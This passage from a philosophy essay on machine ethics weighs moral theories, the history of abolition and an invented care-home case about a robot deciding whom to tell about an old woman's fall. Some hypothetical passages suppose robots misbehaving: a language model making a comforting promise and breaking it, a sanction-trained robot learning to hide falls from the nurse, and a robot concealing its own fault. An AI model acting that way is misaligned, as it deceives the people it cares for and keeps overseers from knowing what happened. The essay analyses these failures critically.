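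This reply works well when people break rules they already accept, like hospital staff who give some patients less pain relief out of prejudice. It is less convincing when the accepted rules are wrong. American slaveholders and abolitionists both quoted the Bible, and pointing to their shared tradition did not settle who had read it correctly. MacIntyre thinks a tradition can run into problems it cannot solve, and its members may then find that a rival tradition explains the failure better. That can take generations, and a care robot cannot wait that long to act. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, ask what designers should do if their whole society is mistaken. They cite the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who looks for institutions and social practices that make such errors less likely.

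Linda Zagzebski offers a different way to pick out good practice. She thinks people can recognize good people, or exemplars, through admiration before they have a theory of goodness, just as they could point to gold long before they knew its atomic number. This would help Berberich and Diepold, who wanted a machine to imitate exemplars but had trouble saying who counts as one.

But people also admire the wrong people. In 1895 citizens of Bristol put up a statue of Edward Colston, with a plaque that called him virtuous and wise. He had given generously to the city's schools and almshouses, and had made part of his fortune from the slave trade. In 2020 protesters threw the statue into the harbour. Zagzebski can reply that she trusts only admiration that survives reflection, and admiration for Colston did not survive it. That seems right, but then the choice of whom to admire depends heavily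 on reflection, which took 125 years in Bristol.

John Rawls described how such reflection might work. A person compares her considered judgements about particular cases with general principles, and adjusts whichever seems less secure until they fit together, a state Rawls called reflective equilibrium. This method is the best answer to the claim that moral standards come from theory alone. If a theory implied that slavery was permissible, most people would reject the theory, so the judgement about slavery is evidence about which theories to believe.

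Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, adapt the method to public policy. Policymakers first screen survey data for bias and wording effects, then check which of the remaining preferences fit several serious ethical theories. Moral Machine respondents' preference for saving women fails, because Kantians, utilitarians and Rawlsians would all reject it. Utilitarians and Rawlsians support the preference for saving more lives. The theories disagree about age, since a utilitarian would favour the young, who have more life ahead of them, while the German commission's Kantian rule forbids this. Savulescu and colleagues admit they have no ready procedure for such cases.

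The philosopher Peter Singer distrusts this procedure because he thinks many particular moral judgements come from discarded religions and outdated customs, and that it would be best to forget them. Savulescu and colleagues reply that ethical theories also rest on intuitions, usually those of a handful of philosophers with unusual lives. Singer's worry is still serious, because an ingenious slaveholder could also have made his judgements and principles fit together. This coherence is more reassuring when the people seeking it have heard from everyone affected.

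These replies make the dilemma less severe, since people can criticise a practice without standing outside all practice. But they don't give designers a standard they can use. What people now do and approve of is sometimes wrong. A broader notion of practice that also includes every criticism people would eventually accept may be a perfectly good standard, but nobody can yet test a machine against it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) proposes a more practical aim for designers, which is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection. It then matters a great deal whose endorsement designers seek.

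### What changed people's minds about the slave trade

Savulescu and colleagues mention the view that moral progress, including the abolition of the slave trade, is due to reason and careful theorising. Britain's abolition gives this view some support. In 1785 Cambridge University held a Latin essay competition on whether it was lawful to enslave people against their will. Thomas Clarkson entered to win the prize, was horrified by what he read for his essay, and spent much of his life campaigning against slavery.

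But the main principle was not new. In 1688 four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, had protested against slavery by appealing to the golden rule, that people should treat others as they would want to be treated. Although nearly everyone in Britain professed this rule, British ships carried enslaved people for another 119 years.

Changes in feeling helped put the principle into effect. From 1788 campaigners circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes*, which showed how tightly its owners could pack people below deck. A few years later, by Clarkson's estimate, some 300,000 people were refusing to eat West Indian sugar.

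The people who had been wronged did much to move them. In 1783 Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, told the campaigner Granville Sharp about the slave ship *Zong*, whose crew had thrown more than 130 Africans overboard and whose owners then claimed insurance for them. In his autobiography, published in 1789, Equiano asked Christian readers how they reconciled the slave trade with the golden rule, and the book sold widely. Enslaved people also resisted by force. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 but left slavery in place. In late 1831 as many as 60,000 enslaved people rose up in Jamaica, and less than two years later Parliament voted to abolish slavery in most of the empire.

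Historians still disagree about how much each of these things mattered, and how much economic interests did. But theory clearly didn't drive the change by itself. People knew the golden rule throughout, and more of them came to apply it to the enslaved, partly because the enslaved made themselves heard.

If a language model had been trained on everything in print in English in 1780, its training data would have contained the golden rule thousands of times. The data would also have contained far more writing by merchants and planters than by the people they had enslaved. The model could probably have produced a good argument against the slave trade if asked, but a survey of its users' opinions would have given its developers little reason to ask for one.

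## What each position tells a designer to build

An invented case shows how the positions differ in practice. Edith is 82 and lives in a care home. She has early memory loss, but she follows the news and usually wins at cards. A robot in her room fetches things, chats with her and watches for accidents. At nine one evening it sees her trip on a rug and fall. She gets up by herself, says that nothing hurts, and asks the robot not to tell her daughter Clare, who has been talking about moving her to a locked ward.

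A good human carer would probably notice that Edith's request concerns only Clare. The night nurse needs to know about the fall, because a head injury may not show for hours and someone who has fallen once is more likely to fall again. Clare has a weaker claim to know as long as Edith can still make such decisions for herself, and early memory loss alone does not take that ability away. So the carer would tell Edith that the nurse had to know, report the fall, and leave it to Edith to tell Clare, at least for that night. Some people would want Clare to know at once, but few would want the robot to tell nobody or to deceive Edith.

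### Five robots in Edith's room

A designer who trusted fixed rules would keep the robot's job narrow. The robot would need only a fall sensor, Edith's answer when it asks whether she is hurt, and a form that lists whom the home may inform about what. It would alert the nurse after every fall and inform relatives according to the form. Suppose Edith agreed on the form two years ago that the home could tell Clare about falls, but now asks the robot not to. The robot still messages Clare within a minute, because nobody gave it a way to register that Edith has changed her mind. A new rule could let her latest request override the form, but the robot would then need a record of whether she was still capable of making that decision, and somebody would have to keep the record up to date.

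A language model with a written statement of values could take in much more, including Edith's exact words, her care notes and months of earlier conversation. It would probably come close to the good carer's answer and put it kindly. But it might fail under pressure. If Edith begged it to promise not to tell anyone, it might agree in order to comfort her, then report the fall anyway because its instructions required it. A harder moment could come on Sunday, when Clare asks the robot whether her mother has been all right. It cannot honestly say yes, and if it refused to answer, Clare would work out nearly everything. A careful model would have warned Edith about this on the night.

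Nobody has yet built a robot that learned to look after people through years of bodily and social experience, so we can only guess what it would do. It might be the best of the five at noticing that Edith was hiding a sore wrist, since it would know how she usually moved and would have fallen many times itself. It might also pick up a junior carer's faults. If it had left the rug rumpled and had learned to dread being told off, it would have its own motive for keeping the fall quiet, and Edith's request would give it an excuse.

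A robot that learned from local sanctions would decide whom to tell based on how people had reacted to its earlier reports. Relatives complained loudly when they found out late about a fall, but residents seldom complained when the robot broke their confidences, and Edith may not remember by morning that she asked for anything. The robot would therefore learn to ring Clare. In a home where the managers disliked paperwork and scolded it for reporting every stumble, it might learn not to tell even the nurse.

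The fifth robot refers the decision to a person. It tells Edith it is calling the nurse, reports both the fall and the request, and makes no promises. This is nearly what the good carer would do. This design works badly if the nurse has forty residents and lets the calls pile up, or if she approves every suggestion on her screen. Edith may also stop telling the robot things once she realises it passes them on.

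The designs also differ in how people could correct them and who would have to answer for a mistake:

| Design | How people correct it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | The manager changes a rule or a form, and every robot follows the change at once | The home for its policy, and the manufacturer for faulty sensors |
| Language model | Staff explain the mistake or save a note, or the developer retrains the model, which may change other behaviour too | The developer for the model's general conduct, and the home for the tasks it gave the model |
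| Robot with an upbringing | Its teachers explain, demonstrate and disapprove, perhaps for months | Its makers and teachers, unless it becomes able to answer for itself |
| Learner of local sanctions | The home gives somebody the job of objecting on behalf of residents | The managers, who chose whose reactions it would learn from |
| Machine that refers decisions | The home trains the nurse or hires another, and engineers adjust when the robot calls | The nurse for her decision, and the home for whether she had time to make it well |

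A sensible designer would combine several of these approaches. A fixed rule could make the robot report every fall to the nurse, a language model could handle the conversation with Edith, and a nurse who knew the family could decide about Clare. The robot would then make few moral decisions itself, though some critics think it should make none.

### Whether to build artificial moral agents at all

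In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, two of these critics, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), found all the usual reasons for building such machines inadequate. A lift door can crush somebody, but a sensor that stops it from closing can prevent this without any moral reasoning. They accept that robots will increasingly work in hospitals and nursing homes, but therapy dogs work there too, and nobody expects them to make decisions about care. Similarly, a program called Corti analyses emergency calls and estimates whether the caller is at risk of a heart attack, but a human operator decides what to do.

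They also doubt that designers know which uses of a machine are immoral. For example, a car that will not start for a driver who has been drinking could stop a woman from escaping a violent partner, even though the feature seems like a good idea. They recommend a moratorium on selling artificial moral agents and tell machine ethicists to come up with better reasons for making them.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan agree that a toaster only needs to be safe, but they argue that safety is not enough in three kinds of situation. First, a machine may be able to prevent a harm it did not cause. A merely safe robot, for example, would not pull anybody out of a river. Second, two people's safety may conflict. Third, safety may conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses medicine. In such situations, they think the machine needs moral judgement if referring the decision to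 a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate. They add that a car with a fixed rule, which leaves the woman stranded whatever her reasons, is hardly better than a car that could consider them.

Edith's case is a conflict between safety and autonomy, and a robot designed only for safety might well report her fall to everybody. But a nurse is on duty, and the question of whether to tell Edith's daughter, Clare, can wait until morning. Edith has just asked the robot for a promise, though, and it has to reply now. By Formosa and Ryan's test, the robot therefore needs enough moral judgement to answer Edith honestly and kindly, but not enough to decide what Clare should know.

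Formosa and Ryan compare a robot's owner to a dog owner, who can be responsible for what his dog does without controlling its every move. Where nobody seems fully responsible, they think laws can fill the gap, for example by making everyone who uses a self-driving car pay into an insurance scheme. This would compensate the victims, but it would not satisfy someone who wanted a particular person punished. They also take seriously the worry that people who hand moral work to machines will lose the skills it requires, and they consider this a reason for special caution in care work. For example, a young carer who never had to answer a request like Edith's might not learn how to do it.

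Sison and Redín (2021) argue in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)* that neither side says clearly enough what a moral agent is. In their view, a moral agent acts voluntarily and chooses its ends, whereas a machine chooses only the means to a goal set by its algorithm. They think calling a cash machine honest because it pays out the right sum is the same mistake a child makes in calling a favourite doll good. They also think machines only engage in what Aristotle called *poiesis*, or production, which aims at a result separate from the activity, and not in *praxis*, or action, which is worth doing well for its own sake. A pot can be excellent whatever its maker was like, but whether somebody acted generously depends partly on the person.

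The distinction helps to explain what Edith might want. If she only wants Clare not to find out, a locked filing cabinet would serve her as well as a friend. But she may want somebody to keep faith with her, which a cabinet cannot do and, on the Aristotelian view, a robot cannot do either. The point about goals is less convincing, because a nurse on duty does not choose the aims of nursing either, though she did choose the job and can refuse a wicked order. Developers now train models to refuse some orders too. It is hard to say whether this is anything like the nurse's refusal, and saying that the model follows an algorithm does not settle the question.

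Sison and Redín are more persuasive when they deny that artificial moral agents are inevitable. Formosa and Ryan rely heavily on the example of emergency braking, where a car has no time to consult anyone. But people decided to put such cars on the road and could restrict them by law, just as a government that owns landmines has no duty to lay them. Sison and Redín reject the need for artificial moral agents, but they share Formosa and Ryan's preference for judging each use of a machine in its context, an approach Sison and Redín liken to Aristotle's practical wisdom.

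### Training machines as people train dogs

Another proposal is to stop using human moral agents as the model. It starts from the claim that today's machines, unlike people, have no moral standing, have no well-being that anyone could harm, and cannot bear responsibility. People differ from one another in vulnerability and moral capability, but only by degree, and a child is still developing the abilities her parents have. On this view, the difference between people and machines is one of kind, called deep agential diversity.

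Designers who try to imitate everything a human moral agent can do will fail, because people not only apply the rules they live by but also question them and change them together. Designers may succeed in building a machine that only applies the rules reliably, but it will lack the part of morality through which people settle their differences.

The alternative is to domesticate robots, as people have domesticated dogs. A dog can learn not to bite the postman without understanding why biting is wrong, and people have lived fairly safely with dogs for thousands of years. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing people, but today an animal's owner is responsible for what it does. Robots would likewise follow rules people made, and people would remain responsible. The rules would be stricter for more autonomous robots and for those with more dependent users, such as people with dementia.

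This is good advice about responsibility, but it doesn't change the designer's task much. A well-trained machine of this kind would have functional morality, which is all that Allen and his colleagues set out to build. The comparison with dogs also fails in Edith's room, because a dog can't repeat a secret. Once a machine can talk, people will confide in it and ask its advice, and its trainers can't settle in advance everything it should say.

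### Starting from the job

Stenseke also advises designers not to replicate human moral agency, and he outlines what they could do instead. Most machine ethicists have started with a moral theory and looked for a way to program it. He would start with a particular human practice:

1. Choose a practice in which handing moral decisions to a machine is desirable and defensible, for instance because the machine could prevent harm that people cannot.
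2. List what the machine will be able to sense and do there.
3. List the norms of the practice, including professional codes and what people expect of whoever normally does the job.
4. Work out what abilities the machine needs to meet those norms, and whether engineers can build them with existing methods.
5. If they cannot, do something else instead of building the machine.

A designer might, for instance, model a self-driving car on a chauffeur who drives smoothly. In Edith's home, the designer would use the third step to find the policy on falls, the confidentiality rules and what residents expect of a carer they have confided in.

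One advantage is that people have less to agree on. Edith's robot has only a handful of options, and people who disagree about why confidences matter may well choose the same one. A second advantage is that the robot has less to calculate. If a plan involves 40 yes-or-no choices in a row, there are 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible plans, and each further choice doubles the number. Stenseke shows that many of the problems that moral theories pose become unmanageable in this way unless something narrows them down. A machine that tried to trace every consequence of ringing Clare would not finish in time to decide whether to ring her.

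But if the staff routinely tell relatives everything because the relatives pay the fees, a robot modelled on them will do the same. Stenseke's first step requires designers to justify handing a decision to a machine, but they should also ask whether people were making that decision well.

### Decisions to keep for people

It might be wrong to hand some decisions over to a machine even if it made them perfectly. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)*, Semler (2025) imagines a machine that acts for moral reasons but feels nothing, and thinks there would sometimes be grounds to prefer a human. Such a machine would have no interests that anyone could harm, so it could not be an equal partner in a relationship. It also could not feel guilt, affection or regret.

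Semler's thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), applies this to several jobs. In one case, a mechanic decides whether to move a customer up the queue because she wants to get home to a sick cat. Semler thinks the mechanic might as well be a machine, since the customer only needs somebody to weigh her claim fairly and compensate her if things go wrong. But Semler wants a human commander to decide whether to send a soldier on a mission the soldier might not survive, because soldiers need to feel solidarity and the commander should have to live with the decision. Semler would accept a machine as a doctor for a single screening, but she sees reasons to prefer a human for long-term treatment.

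Semler would also keep machines off juries, because a machine could never be in the defendant's position. This argument is less convincing than the one about the commander. A defendant facing a prejudiced jury might gladly give up the right to be judged by his equals if a machine would decide his case on the evidence.

Semler says that people might entrust secrets to a true artificial moral agent, because it would take its obligation seriously, but that they cannot expect this of existing companion apps. A robot built today should therefore not encourage Edith to confide in it as though it were a friend. But Semler also argues that people affected by a decision may sometimes agree to let a machine make it, and that this choice should be theirs, not that of whoever wants to hand the decision over. Edith might prefer a robot because it has no feelings about her, as some people would rather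 tell their troubles to a stranger. Her preference should then count for much more than the home's wish to save on staff.

### A robot that people could wrong

Semler concludes that people could reprogram or destroy her imagined machine whenever that was useful, and could even punish it for things it had not done, because nobody could wrong it. Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, also think a future machine without consciousness might be a limited moral agent without being a moral patient, though they deny that current systems are genuine agents. Designers who want a machine to have needs and feelings of its own cannot assume that people could treat it as Semler describes.

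The philosopher Metzinger, in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics*, proposes that nobody should create conscious suffering in artificial agents, or even risk it, without good reasons. He imagines researchers asking an ethics committee to let them breed babies with mental disabilities to study how they develop. Any decent committee would refuse. Metzinger expects the first conscious machines to be in much the same position as those babies, because their designers would make mistakes and the machines would probably see and hear badly, move clumsily and often fail to keep themselves in a stable state.

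Advocates of homeostatic robots want to add the feature that would make these failures hurt. A person's emotional sense of herself depends on the parts of the brain that regulate her body. Metzinger argues that if a conscious machine's sense of itself depended in the same way on the mechanisms that kept it running, it would have a built-in concern for its own existence and would feel a loss of control over its internal state as pain. This pain could be so unlike ours that the machine's makers would not recognise it.

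Formosa and Ryan answer a similar objection by pointing out that babies can suffer too, which is a reason to look after them rather than not to have any. But parents know roughly what hurts a baby, and doctors and courts can protect it. Engineers might not know what would hurt a robot, and Metzinger points out that nobody represents artificial systems that might suffer on ethics committees or in law.

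Suppose engineers gave Edith's robot a vulnerable body in the hope that it would care about her. If it still felt nothing, then by Véliz's standard Edith's fall would not matter to it, and the engineers would have gained only better behaviour. They might get that more safely with the reward signals Stenseke suggests, which serve some of the functions of preferences without any experience of suffering. If the robot did feel, its concern for Edith might be real. But the home would then own a creature that could be frightened or in pain and could not resign, and would probably plan to replace it with a newer model in a few years.

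Metzinger's principle allows an exception for good reasons, and decent care for old people might be a good reason if there were no other way to provide it. But the night nurse can already care about Edith, and a machine without feelings could do enough of the nurse's other work to give her time to sit with Edith after a fall.
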